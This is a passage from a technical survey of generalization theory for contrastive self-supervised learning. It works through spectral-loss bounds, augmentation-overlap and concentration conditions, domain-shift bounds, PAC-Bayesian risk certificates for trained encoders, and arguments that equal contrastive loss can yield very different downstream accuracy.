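| 0 | 0.98 | 2.08 | 0.01 to 0.50 | 0 |

The bound in the second row is vacuous, although the exact minimiser is as good as the one in the first row. But the useless encoder's loss is only 0.04 higher, so a sampling error of that size in the training loss could lead training to select the useless encoder. Weak connections therefore matter most when data are limited.

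### The finite-sample theorem

Suppose that training uses N unlabelled images and averages the spectral loss over all their views and all pairs of different images. A probe is then fitted to n_ℓ labelled images from m classes. With high probability, the error of the trained encoder and probe is at most a constant times the sum of three terms:

surrogate term: α · log d / h²_{⌊d/2⌋}

sampling term: (c·d/Δ²) · ( Rad_{N/2} + √(log(2/δ)/N) + δ )

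label-fitting term: m·S·√(d/n_ℓ) + √(log(1/δ)/n_ℓ)

The three terms correspond to the three gaps in the first section. Rad_{N/2} is the Rademacher complexity of a single coordinate of the encoder on N/2 inputs. The sample size is N/2 because N images form only N/2 pairs that share no image. The proof thus allows an image to appear in many pairs, which the 2019 lemma does not. The factor c is of order (dκ + dκ² + 1)², where κ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate.

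Δ is the eigenvalue gap λ_{⌊3d/4⌋} − λ_d. If it is small, an encoder can replace useful eigenvectors with others while barely increasing the loss, as in the second row of the table. The theorem therefore divides the sampling error by Δ². It also requires d to be at least 4m + 2 and at least twice the number of clusters.

S is the limit on the size of the probe's weights and must be at least 2(d + 1)/λ_d. The label-fitting term does not contain the encoder's complexity, so a larger network does not need more labels, which is the main advantage of pretraining in the theorem. HaoChen and colleagues describe the number of labels needed as linear in d, but because S also grows with d, the theorem as stated requires on the order of d³ labels.

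The bound requires far more data than is practical. For example, if d = 128, m = 10, κ = 1, λ₉₆ = 1 and λ₁₂₈ = 0.5, then Δ = 0.5 and the factor in front of the sampling term is about 34 million. If Rad_{N/2} falls like 1/√N, reducing the sampling term to 1 takes more than 10¹⁵ images, and the label-fitting term needs 3.4 billion labels.

All of this concerns the graph of possible views, not the graph of the training images. Two training images almost never share an exact view, so the training graph has almost no edges. The link between the two graphs comes from the encoder class, which must be simple enough to have low Rademacher complexity and rich enough to contain a minimiser of the population loss. HaoChen and colleagues assume the second condition. They also argue that connectivity is good and label disagreement is low, but they measure neither. For connectivity, they cite earlier experiments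 by Colin Wei and others.

### Overlap, concentration and distance

Three other papers describe the links between images differently and cover the more common logistic loss. They are *Chaos is a Ladder* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* by Huang, Yi and colleagues (2021), and *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* by Cui, Wen and Wang (2025).

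| Paper | Condition on the views | What the paper measures on real images |
|---|---|---|
| HaoChen and colleagues | Few views shared between classes, well-connected clusters | Neither quantity |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Chains of training images with identical views join each class | A nearest-neighbour substitute for overlap, on three datasets |
| Huang and colleagues | Most images in a class have some pair of nearby views | The share of images outside this main part, on CIFAR-10 |
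| Cui and colleagues | None, but two distances enter the bound | Approximations of both distances, on two datasets |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues first bound the surrogate gap using only the assumption that augmentation never changes an image's class. Let V be the average squared distance of a representation from its class average. For representations of length 1, k negatives and m equally likely classes,

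C(f) − √V − V/2 − O(1/√k) ≤ D_all(f) + log(k/m) ≤ C(f) + √V + O(1/√k)

where C omits the "1 +" inside the logarithm. The variance V takes the place of the independence assumption. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Awasthi and colleagues, a typical representation was 42° from its class average. This corresponds to V ≈ 0.45, so the upper and lower bounds would be about 1.56 apart even with unlimited negatives.

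Two further assumptions make V zero. One is that any two training images of a class are linked by a chain of images in which each shares a view with the next. The other is perfect alignment, meaning that all views of an image have the same representation. Images that share a view then have the same representation, so all training images of the class do too.

HaoChen and colleagues point out that training images almost never share a view, which conflicts with the first of these assumptions, and Cui and colleagues make the same objection. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, the extended version of the 2022 paper, weakens the assumption of perfect alignment and relates the bounds to the graph's eigenvalues. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (2025) relaxes the remaining assumption by allowing some views to lose their original label.

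To measure overlap, Wang, Zhang and colleagues take many views of each image and compute the confusion ratio, which is how often a view's nearest neighbour in representation space comes from a different image. Stronger cropping raised the ratio before training, and accuracy was highest at a moderate ratio. A score based on the ratio before and after training tracked accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 as the cropping strength varied. The score needs no labels, so it is useful for choosing augmentations, but it cannot distinguish helpful overlap within a class from harmful overlap between classes.

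The same measurements are evidence against the theorem's conclusion. If every class collapsed to a point, a view's nearest neighbour would usually come from another image, and the final ratio would be close to 1. In the successful runs the ratio fell towards zero, so views of one image remained closer to each other than to views of other images. Real encoders group classes without collapsing them, and V stays positive.

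### Concentrated classes

Huang and colleagues do not require identical views. They define the augmented distance between two images as the smallest distance between any view of one and any view of the other. An augmentation scheme is a (σ, δ)-augmentation if every class has a main part that contains at least a fraction σ of its images, with all augmented distances in it at most δ. Let R_ε be the fraction of images with two views whose representations are more than ε apart. If the class averages are far enough apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class average has an error of at most

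(1 − σ) + R_ε

This looks much simpler than the other bounds, but the separation condition is strict. Suppose that all representations have length r, the class averages are perpendicular and also have length close to r, and the encoder is L-Lipschitz. The condition then requires

2(1 − σ) + R_ε/p_min + σ(Lδ + 2ε)/r < 0.27

where p_min is the probability of the rarest class. The main part must therefore contain at least 87% of every class. With 100 equal classes, R_ε must be below 0.27%.

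The theory has difficulty guaranteeing an R_ε that low. The paper bounds the square of R_ε by the average squared distance between the representations of two views, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of continuous augmentation parameters. With four parameters (such as brightness, contrast, saturation and hue), ε = 0.5 and all Lipschitz constants equal to 1, the bound on R_ε is below 1 only if the average squared distance is below about 10⁻¹⁹.

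The experiments support the qualitative claim. With all five augmentations, SimCLR reached 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 88.5% without horizontal flips, to 83.5% when colour distortion was also removed, and to 63.2% when the conversion to grey was removed as well. Huang and colleagues also computed 1 − σ for all ten pairs of augmentations. Cropping with colour distortion had the smallest value and the lowest error, and the four pairs that included cropping ranked nearly the same on both measures.

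This correlation does not establish that the separation condition held. Adding augmentations can only reduce the augmented distance, so concentration alone always favours stronger augmentation. The harm from excessive augmentation appears in the theory through R_ε and the assumption that different classes never share a view.

### A trade-off between two distances

Cui and colleagues put this cost directly into the bound. For two images of the same class, their near distance is the distance from a random view of one to the closest view of the other. For a single image, the far distance is the largest distance between any two of its views. Both are distances between representations. If an image's own representation is the average over its views, and no representation is longer than 1, the result is

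D_all(f) ≤ [ C(f) − collision term + near + far ] / (1 − τ_k)

where near and far are averages over images. Without the averaging assumption, the far distance has a coefficient of 5. Nozawa and Sato had treated the effect of augmentation as a nearly constant correction, and these two distances replace it. The proof needs neither shared views nor perfect alignment.

The factor 1/(1 − τ_k) brings back the collision problem of the 2019 bound. With ten equal classes and ten negatives, the factor is 2.9. If the two distances summed to 0.8, they would contribute 2.3 to the bound, as much as the loss of an encoder that maps every image to the origin. A finite-sample version adds a Rademacher term over all triplets of anchor, positive and negative. This term has no explicit factor of k, but its sum over triplets still grows with k.

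To explain why certain augmentations work, Cui and colleagues model an image as made up of meaningful areas, such as wheels and windscreens. A small crop is more likely to fall inside one area, where it resembles a crop of the same area in another image. Colour changes then make the two crops more similar, but they cannot make a wheel resemble a windscreen. This fits an earlier SimCLR result, in which probe accuracy was 18.8% with colour distortion alone and 56.3% with both colour distortion and cropping.

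They also trained SimCLR with different crop sizes and colour settings on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Stronger augmentation reduced the near distance and increased the far distance, both in pixels and in representations. The setting with the smallest sum of the two distances also gave the highest probe accuracy. However, they drew only two views per image and took the extreme values within each class, whereas the theorem takes extremes over all possible views and averages over images. So the experiment supports the trade-off but doesn't give a value for the bound.

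### Downstream data that differ from the training data

All the bounds so far assume that the labelled task uses the same population of images as pretraining. In *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, Alvandi and Rezaei return to the latent-class model and let the class averages move. Suppose that each downstream class average μ′_c is within ε of the pretraining average μ_c. The mean classifier's margin then changes by at most 2Rε, and the hinge and natural-log logistic losses change by no more than the margin does. With one negative and ℓ(0) = 1, the 2019 bound becomes

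D′_μ(f) ≤ (C(f) − τ)/(1 − τ) + 2Rε

The last term has a minus sign in the paper, which would mean that a larger shift improves the guarantee. This must be an error, because the bias can have either sign, so a valid upper bound has to add its largest absolute value.

The guarantee is sensitive to small shifts. In the earlier example with 100 classes and a contrastive risk of 0.30, the downstream bound was 0.29. With R = 1, a shift of 0.1 raises the bound to 0.49, barely better than guessing in a two-way task.

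The definition of downstream risk also leaves out part of the shift, because the classifier uses the new class averages but the test inputs still come from the pretraining classes. If the representations of the test inputs could also move by up to η, the loss could rise by another 2Rη.

Alvandi and Rezaei tested the role of the mean shift on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption at five severity levels. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the class averages moved further from those of the clean images. The same pattern appeared when they estimated the original averages by clustering, without labels. They also used PACS, which has seven object classes in four visual styles. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a linear probe on the contrastive encoder.

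| Style | Mean shift | Two-way tasks | Seven-way task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 3.43 | 81.5 | 31.3 |
| Art painting | 4.65 | 76.6 | 25.1 |
| Cartoon | 5.50 | 72.5 | 50.0 |
| Sketch | 7.72 | 66.4 | 26.0 |

Two-way accuracy falls steadily as the shift grows, but seven-way accuracy is highest for cartoons, which have the second-largest shift. The paper describes the results as confirming the theory, but only the two-way results support this. With only four styles, that trend could also arise because some styles are inherently harder to classify.

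A class that did not occur in pretraining has no original average to compare with, so Alvandi and Rezaei use the closest point in the convex hull of the pretraining averages (the set of all their weighted averages). If the new class average is a distance r from that point, the bias grows by at most 2LRr, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

A new class can be at distance zero and still be hard to recognise. Suppose that two pretraining classes sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that half of a new class falls on each point. The new class's average, (½, ½), lies in the convex hull, so its distance is zero. In a two-way task against the first class, the mean classifier scores the new-class inputs at (1, 0) as ½ for the new class and 1 for the first class, so it misclassifies half of the new class.

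## Bounds computed as numbers for trained networks

At realistic sample sizes, most of the bounds so far exceed the largest possible loss, as the Rademacher bounds do with 256 negatives. A few papers compute a bound for a trained encoder and get a number below that maximum. Such a bound is non-vacuous but can still be uninformative, because an encoder that maps every input to the same point also has a loss below the maximum. Comparing each number with the loss of this constant encoder, or with guessing, is a stricter test.

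### A bound for a randomised encoder

Nearly all of these papers use PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to an encoder with random weights. Training produces a probability distribution Q over the weights, usually a separate normal distribution for each one, and the encoder draws fresh weights from Q at each use. The user must also choose a second distribution P, called the prior, without looking at the sample. Write C(Q) and Ĉ(Q) for the contrastive risk and the empirical contrastive risk, averaged over Q. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent tuples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

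C(Q) ≤ Ĉ(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also appears in the retrieval guarantee, here taken between two distributions over weights. It is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged. If training shifts the mean of one weight by Δ and keeps its standard deviation s, that weight adds Δ²/(2s²) to the divergence.

The small network from the earlier examples has about 58,000 weights. If training shifts each of them by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 290, and with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound on the gap is 0.12. If it shifts each by a full standard deviation, the divergence is 29,000 and the bound is 1.2, which is vacuous. A larger s reduces the divergence for the same shifts, but it also adds noise to the weights, which tends to raise the training loss.

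A bound over a whole class uses Rad(F), which has the same value whichever encoder training selects, so encoders that training would never choose still make the bound worse. KL(Q‖P) depends only on how the trained distribution Q differs from the prior P. The two approaches agree for a finite class of m encoders if P gives them equal probability and Q puts all its probability on one of them, because the divergence is then log m, the same term as in the union bound.

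The proof, due to David McAllester, rests on an inequality that holds for any function φ of the encoder:

E_Q φ(f) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P exp(φ(f))

Take φ(f) = 2(n − 1)(C(f) − Ĉ(f))². For one fixed encoder, Hoeffding's inequality makes large gaps rare enough that the expectation of exp(φ(f)) over training samples is at most 2n. The prior P does not depend on the sample, so the average of exp(φ(f)) over P also has expectation at most 2n. By Markov's inequality, this average exceeds 2n/δ with probability at most δ. That probability statement does not involve Q, so the inequality above can be applied to every Q at once. The square of the average gap is at most the average of the squared gap, and solving for the average gap gives the bound.

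### The 2019 framework with a prior

In *PAC-Bayesian Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Nozawa, Germain and Guedj (2019) replaced the Rademacher step of the 2019 theorem with a PAC-Bayesian one. The Jensen bound on the downstream risk holds for each encoder, so it also holds on average over Q. They bounded C(Q) with a result by Olivier Catoni, which is tighter than the square-root form. Because the divergence has a simple formula for normal distributions, they could train a network by minimising the bound, adjusting the mean and standard deviation of every weight.

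The experiments used a network with two convolutional layers and a linear output layer on CIFAR-100, and a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on AUSLAN, a set of recorded hand movements for 95 signs of Australian sign language. Positives came from the anchor's labelled class, and each anchor had four negatives. The certified quantity is the contrastive zero-one risk, the probability that a negative scores higher than the positive, for which guessing gives 0.5. The table compares choosing the training settings by validation loss with choosing them by the bound.

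| Dataset | Settings chosen by | Two-way accuracy (%) | KL(Q‖P) | Test risk | Certified risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Validation loss | 90.0 | 30,894 | 0.197 | 0.718 |
| CIFAR-100 | Bound | 75.4 | 1,333 | 0.327 | 0.437 |
| AUSLAN | Validation loss | 85.3 | 10,018 | 0.185 | 0.417 |
| AUSLAN | Bound | 82.6 | 2,054 | 0.220 | 0.361 |

All four certificates are below 1, so Nozawa and colleagues call them non-vacuous. But the more accurate CIFAR-100 encoder, which matches ordinary contrastive training (89.4%), has a certificate worse than guessing. Choosing the settings by the bound brings the certificate below 0.5 but lowers accuracy by almost 15 points, because this method selects encoders that stay close to their random starting weights. On AUSLAN, it lowers accuracy by less than three points.

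Even the better numbers rely on a theorem that requires independent tuples, and the experiment's tuples are not independent. The published CIFAR-100 values correspond to one tuple per training image, but each tuple contains several images, so the tuples must share them. With four negatives and a block size of two, a tuple holds 11 images, so 50,000 images would fill only about 4,500 tuples without overlap. With the same training risk and divergence, that sample size would raise the certificate from 0.437 to about 0.70.

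The certificates also do not extend to classification. Nozawa and colleagues reported them for the contrastive zero-one risk, which gives no bound on D_μ because the zero-one loss is not convex and the Jensen step fails. The theorem for convex losses does bound D_μ, but they used it as a training objective rather than to compute the certificates.

They also proved a bound that allows dependent tuples. It replaces KL(Q‖P) with the χ² divergence, which is at least exp(KL(Q‖P)) − 1, and log(1/δ) with 1/δ. When KL(Q‖P) is 1,333, the χ² divergence exceeds 10^578, so the bound is extremely large.

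### Batches that reuse positives as negatives

SimCLR takes an anchor's negatives from the rest of its batch, so one image affects the loss of every anchor in the batch. The simplest way to handle this dependence is to treat each batch as a single data point, but then 10,000 images in batches of 250 count as only 40 data points.

Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning*, found two ways to keep n as the number of images. The first relies on each image having only a limited effect on the total. If k is the number of negatives per anchor, replacing one image changes its own loss by at most 4/T and each of the k other losses in the batch by at most log((k + e^{2/T})/(k + 1)). The average loss over n images therefore changes by at most c/n, where

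c = 4/T + k·log((k + e^{2/T})/(k + 1))

McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions with this property, can then replace Hoeffding's in McAllester's proof. The only change to the bound is a factor of c in front of the square root. With k = 249, c is about 10 at T = 1, 56 at T = 0.5 and 1,140 at T = 0.2.

The second method removes the dependence. For a given anchor, the sum of exp(score/T) over its negatives is close to the sum's expected value. Replacing the sum with that value plus a safety margin leaves one independent term per pair, so an ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound applies. The margin increases the loss, but it enters inside a logarithm, so a low temperature loosens the bound less than in the first method.

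They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using 80% of the 50,000 training images to learn the prior. They then trained Q on all the images and computed the certificates on the 20% not used for the prior. In the next table, k = 249 and δ = 0.04. The accuracy is that of a linear probe fitted after removing the network's projection head (its last layers).

| | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
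|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (%) | 63.5 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Test loss | 4.95 | 4.64 | 4.26 | 2.71 |
| Certified loss, first method | 5.20 | 5.33 | 6.27 | 43.8 |
| Certified loss, second method | 5.54 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 6.22 |
| Certified loss, batches as data points | 7.10 | 7.56 | 7.96 | 9.45 |
| Certified loss, dependent-tuple bound | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Test zero-one risk | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
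| Certified zero-one risk, first method | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.093 |

A constant encoder has a loss of log 250 ≈ 5.52 at every temperature. At T = 1, the best certificate is 0.32 below this. Two random images have an average score of at least zero, so the average margin is at most 1 and no encoder can get a loss below 4.53 at this temperature. The certificate therefore guarantees about a third of the possible improvement. At T = 0.5, the certificate is only 0.03 below the constant encoder's loss, and at T = 0.2 it is above it. The certified loss gets worse as the probe's accuracy improves, so choosing the temperature by this certificate would select the least accurate encoder.

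The certificates are much better for the zero-one risk. Replacing one image changes its own term by at most 1 and the others by at most 1 in total, so c = 2 at every temperature. At T = 0.2, the certificate guarantees that a positive scores below a random negative at most 9.3% of the time, and the rate on test data is 2.0%. Treating batches as data points gives a risk certificate of 0.417 at best. Apart from ties, the zero-one risk is one minus the retrieval measure A of Li and colleagues, so the 9.3% certificate guarantees an A of at least about 0.91. For a three-layer network on MNIST, the certificates range from 0.088 to 0.113 and the test risks from 0.036 to 0.057.

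The 2019 dependent-tuple bound gives values near 3 for the same risk, which cannot exceed 1. These values understate the bound because Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar computed them with KL(Q‖P) in place of the larger χ² divergence. KL(Q‖P) is about 13 here, so with the correct χ² term the bound would be above 500.

### From the certified loss to a labelled task

The same paper extends the two-sided bound of Bao and colleagues to augmented pairs and a temperature. Let ν be the average distance of a representation from its class average. For m equally likely classes and representations of length 1, the best linear probe W satisfies

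D(f, W) ≤ ν/T + C(f) + log(m/k) + 2 log cosh(1/T)

The first term replaces the assumption that an anchor and its positive are independent given their class. At low temperatures the last term is very large, so a second bound removes the temperature from the exponentials:

D(f, W) ≤ log m + ν + T·C(f) + min{ T·(log(m/k) + 2 log cosh(1/T)), 2 log cosh(1) }

In an earlier version of the paper, van Elst and Ghoshdastidar give the complete results for CIFAR-10, with the probe on the projected features.

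| | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bound of Bao and colleagues | 3.27 | 4.03 | 5.30 | 12.59 |
| Smaller of the two new bounds | 3.27 | 4.03 | 4.95 | 4.61 |
| Actual loss of the probe | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.75 |

The second bound is a large improvement at T = 0.2, but none of these numbers is informative about the encoder, because a probe with all its weights at zero has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.30 and the best probe can never do worse. A better encoder would hardly help. With ten classes and 249 negatives, the second bound always exceeds log 10, because its remaining terms add up to a positive number. At T = 1 the first bound cannot fall below 2.18 for any encoder, since C(f) is at least 4.53. The certificate for the sampling gap is therefore informative at T = 1, but the surrogate gap cancels the gain.

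### What the certificates cost

Learning the prior from data makes these certificates small. With a randomly initialised prior, van Elst and Ghoshdastidar observed poor convergence and worse certificates. With the learned prior, the divergence is only about 13 for the whole network, so most of the learning comes from the 80% of the data that the certificate cannot use.

For an organisation that only wants a number for a finished encoder, held-out data give a better one than a PAC-Bayesian bound. Someone could train an ordinary encoder on the same 80% and test it on the remaining 10,000 images. Because the encoder does not depend on those images, McDiarmid's inequality applies directly and adds 2√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) ≈ 0.025 to its measured zero-one risk. If that risk were 0.02, as at T = 0.2, the certificate would be about 0.045, roughly half the PAC-Bayesian certificate of 0.093, and the encoder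 would not need random weights. The PAC-Bayesian version does let Q learn from the last 20% as well.

The networks are also small, and Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar name larger ones, such as the 50-layer networks common in practice, as an open problem. They describe their accuracy of 72.8% as competitive given the size of the network, but other groups reached roughly 90% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR.

Another limitation is that the certificate covers an encoder with random weights, whereas practitioners deploy a fixed one. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) addresses this for predictors in general by certifying a second model, the proxy, and adding a bound on how often the proxy and the target network disagree. If a proxy encoder has a certified zero-one risk of 0.09 and the target orders 2% of the comparisons differently, the target's risk is at most 0.11, plus an allowance for estimating the disagreement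 from a sample. The proxy can come from PAC-Bayesian training or from compressing either the model or the sample, and the target network does not change.

### Other losses and other tuples

*PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Surrogate Relation between Joint Embedding and Supervised Downstream Losses* (Wasserer, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) extends this approach to VICReg, the spectral contrastive loss and Barlow Twins, which aligns two views of an image while keeping the coordinates of the representation uncorrelated. It gives non-vacuous bounds on the expected value of each training loss, and these bounds allow for dependence within batches. It also bounds the squared error of a simple model on the labelled task by the training loss plus a measure of the effect of the augmentations. The paper tests both steps on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and uses the theory to recommend hyperparameters, which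 reduces the search for good settings.

Squared loss is a more convenient target than logistic loss because it converts easily into accuracy. If the label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, a misclassified input has a squared loss of at least one half, so the error rate is at most twice the average squared loss. With ten equally likely classes, the certified squared loss must be below 0.45 to guarantee better accuracy than guessing.

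Meggison, Zhou and Kabán (2026), in *Self-Certified Deep Metric Learning with N-Tuple Losses*, account for tuples that share data points by using a PAC-Bayesian bound for U-statistics, which are averages over all tuples from a sample. The effective sample size is the number of images divided by the tuple size, so larger tuples make the bound worse. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the encoder has to pick the positive from the candidates in each tuple. With one negative per tuple, a four-layer network that used 20% of the data for its prior had a test error of 17% and a certified upper bound of 21%, while guessing would give an error of 50%.

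Meggison and colleagues' results for larger tuples give reason for caution about such certificates. With two, three and four negatives, the reported test errors are 31%, 36% and 41%, but the certificates are 25%, 30% and 23%. A valid upper bound should rarely fall below the test error, but these certificates do in all three cases. One possible cause is that they deliberately put difficult examples into their training batches, which their bound does not take into account. The certificates may also bound a somewhat different risk from the one measured by the reported test errors.

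### The gap between training and test accuracy

*For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) bounds the difference between a simple classifier's training and test accuracy. The classifier is fitted to the representations produced by an encoder that was trained on the same images without labels. The bound does not involve the contrastive loss. Of the three gaps in the first section, it concerns the label-fitting error. It does not measure the surrogate gap, since an encoder that maps every image to the origin gives equally poor training and test accuracy, and the difference between them is near zero.

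Their argument compares normal training with a run in which a small share η of the labels, usually 5%, is replaced by random ones. Let Train and Test be the accuracies after normal training. After noisy training, let Train_η be the accuracy on all the training images and Wrong_η the accuracy on those with a wrong label, both measured against the original labels. Then

Train − Test = (Train − Train_η) + (Wrong_η − Test) + (Train_η − Wrong_η)

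Setting any negative bracket to zero turns this identity into an upper bound. The first bracket is the robustness gap, which is how much the noise lowers training accuracy. The second is the rationality gap. It is positive if the classifier does better on mislabelled images than on unseen ones, which would be odd, because a wrong label should not help. The third is the memorisation gap. A network that fits every label gets all the mislabelled images wrong, so its memorisation gap is close to 1.

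Theorem II bounds the memorisation gap by (1/η)·√(I/2), where I is the mutual information between the label noise on an image and the classifier's error on it. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the noise carries little information about the errors, the accuracy on mislabelled images must be close to the overall accuracy. For n images, I is at most the description length of the simple classifier divided by n. The bound does not depend on the size of the encoder, because the encoder is trained without labels.

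The description length alone would not give a useful number. A linear classifier for ten classes on 2,048 features has 20,480 weights, and even at one bit per weight, the bound for 50,000 images would be about 7.5. Bansal and colleagues therefore estimate I from repeated noisy runs, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. They also take the share of wrong labels to be η, although a randomly replaced label is correct one time in ten on CIFAR-10. Correcting this raises the CIFAR-10 memorisation bound by 11%.

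With the estimated I, the bound on the whole gap is as low as 4% for MoCo v2, another contrastive method, with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. For two larger SimCLR v2 networks on ImageNet it is 47% to 48%. A classifier with 80% training accuracy would then have a guaranteed test accuracy of only about 32%, although guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. The actual gaps on CIFAR-10, without augmenting the images for the classifier, were small:

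| Encoder | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, 50 layers | 94 | 92 |
| AMDIM, another contrastive method | 94 | 87.4 |
| MoCo v2, 18 layers | 69 | 67.6 |
| Network trained with labels throughout | 100 | 86 |

When all the labels were random, the network trained with labels still fitted 100% of them, while the classifiers on contrastive encoders fitted only 15% to 25%.

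A classifier that cannot fit random labels can still have a large generalisation gap, as an example by Bansal and colleagues shows. They change a good encoder so that it returns the zero vector for every image outside the training set. The classifier is trained on the same representations as before, so its training accuracy and memorisation gap do not change, but its test accuracy falls to chance. The whole drop appears in the rationality gap. The example resembles the memorising encoder in the first section, and it is why the bound needs an assumption about rationality.

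In the experiments, the rationality gap was close to zero for most encoders. Adding augmented copies of the images to the classifier's training set shrank the other two gaps but increased the rationality gap, because training and test images then differed more. Bansal and colleagues also prove that a positive rationality gap is lost accuracy that can be recovered by adding each new image to the training set with a random label, retraining, and using the resulting prediction for that image. On average, this raises test accuracy by the rationality gap, up to a term that vanishes as n grows, but it requires a full training run for every prediction.

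This approach needs neither random weights nor a prior, and it works for networks far larger than those with PAC-Bayesian certificates. But it requires many noisy runs of the classifier, and the rationality gap contains the test accuracy itself. Computing the whole bound therefore requires a test set, so the 4% and 48% help explain why the generalization gap is small but do not certify it in advance.

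## Encoders with equal contrastive loss and unequal downstream accuracy

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, prove that if no two images share a view, then for any encoder that minimises the contrastive risk there are others with the same risk but close to chance accuracy on a labelled task. They conclude that a guarantee based only on the loss and the augmentations is vacuous in this case. In the 2019 counterexamples, training rejected a good encoder because a useless one had a lower risk, whereas here the two have the same risk.

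### Four images and two labels

In this example, the data are two photographs of cats and two of dogs, all equally likely, and any view is enough to identify the photograph it came from. Each of two encoders maps all views of a photograph to one point, as follows.

| Photograph | Encoder f | Scrambled encoder g |
|---|---|---|
| First cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second cat | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| First dog | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
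| Second dog | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The two encoders differ only in the positions of the second cat and the first dog, which are swapped. With one negative and T = 1, the margin under both encoders is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so both have a logistic risk of 0.36. Under f, the sum of the two coordinates is positive for cats and negative for dogs. The scrambled encoder g is the four-point encoder from the first section, on which a linear probe gets only half of the views right.

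There are 24 ways to assign the four points to the four photographs. All have the same risk, so if one reaches the lowest possible risk, they all do. In 16 of them the cats are neighbours and a probe can separate the classes, and in the other 8 it cannot.

A larger training set would not help to choose between f and g. Even if the sampling gap were zero for every encoder, both would have a training loss of 0.36, because they differ only in the surrogate gap. A transfer bound that depends on the encoder only through its loss must allow for g's error of one half, so it must allow the same error for f.

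### The same argument for many images

For N equally likely images, the proof starts by replacing the representation of each view with the average over all views of its image. By Jensen's inequality, this cannot raise the contrastive risk. The proof then reassigns the N averaged vectors to the images in any order. The risk stays the same because all pairs of images are equally likely to be drawn as anchor and negative.

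The third step counts labellings. There are nearly 2^N ways to split N images into two equal classes, but a linear classifier on N fixed points in d dimensions can produce at most about N^d different labellings. Most splits are therefore far from anything the classifier can produce, and some reassignment of the vectors turns the true classes into one of those splits. The best linear probe then has an error of at least

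½ − O(√(d log N / N))

With d = 128, the constants in the proof give an error of at least 38% for 50,000 images and 47% for a million.

Averaging can shorten vectors, so encoders whose outputs must have unit length need a different construction. The scrambled encoder gives each view the representation that another image's view had under the same crop and colour change. This works if the pipeline applies the same random transformations to all images, as most pipelines do.

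### Fifty coordinates, ten of them useful

Saunshi and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data. Each input has 50 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and the label depends linearly on the first ten. Augmentation multiplies the other 40 by a random factor between 0 and 1. This changes only what is irrelevant to the label, as a good augmentation should, but it preserves the sign of every coordinate, so no two inputs share a view.

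Linear encoders and two-layer networks were trained on 50,000 inputs, with ten random seeds each. The first two rows below describe encoders that exist in theory, and the other three give the results of training.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4.939 | 100 |
| Scrambled | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network, Adam optimiser | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network, Adam with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
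| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

Among the trained encoders, accuracy rises as the loss gets worse. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changed the loss by only 0.001 but accuracy by 15 points. Saunshi and colleagues chose its strength using downstream accuracy, so the 89.5% accuracy is somewhat inflated, but the comparison still shows how much accuracy can vary at nearly the same loss.

The linear encoder does well because it cannot recover the sign of a shrunken coordinate, as a nonlinear network can. This sign is the same in every view, so for a nonlinear network all 50 signs are equally good for matching views, and the loss does not favour the ten that matter. A linear encoder can use only the shrunken value, which has a correlation of ¾ between two views of an input, compared with 1 for the first ten coordinates. It can therefore lower its loss most by using those ten.

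Saunshi and colleagues turn this into a theorem for encoders that are linear in some fixed set of features. It resembles the bound of HaoChen and colleagues on the augmentation graph, except that the eigenvalues now describe the graph as represented by the features, and the encoder's loss is compared with the best loss in its own class instead of the lowest loss of any function. In a version of the example where the label is the first coordinate, the downstream error is at most 320 times the excess spectral loss. An excess of 0.0015 therefore guarantees better accuracy than guessing, even if some nonlinear encoder has a much lower loss.

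### Architectures on images and text

Saunshi and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR's loss for up to 1,000 epochs: an 18-layer convolutional network (ResNet-18), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. With the full set of augmentations, downstream accuracy rose as the loss fell in much the same way for all three. Without random cropping, architectures with the same loss differed more in accuracy, and the differences were larger still without horizontal flips.

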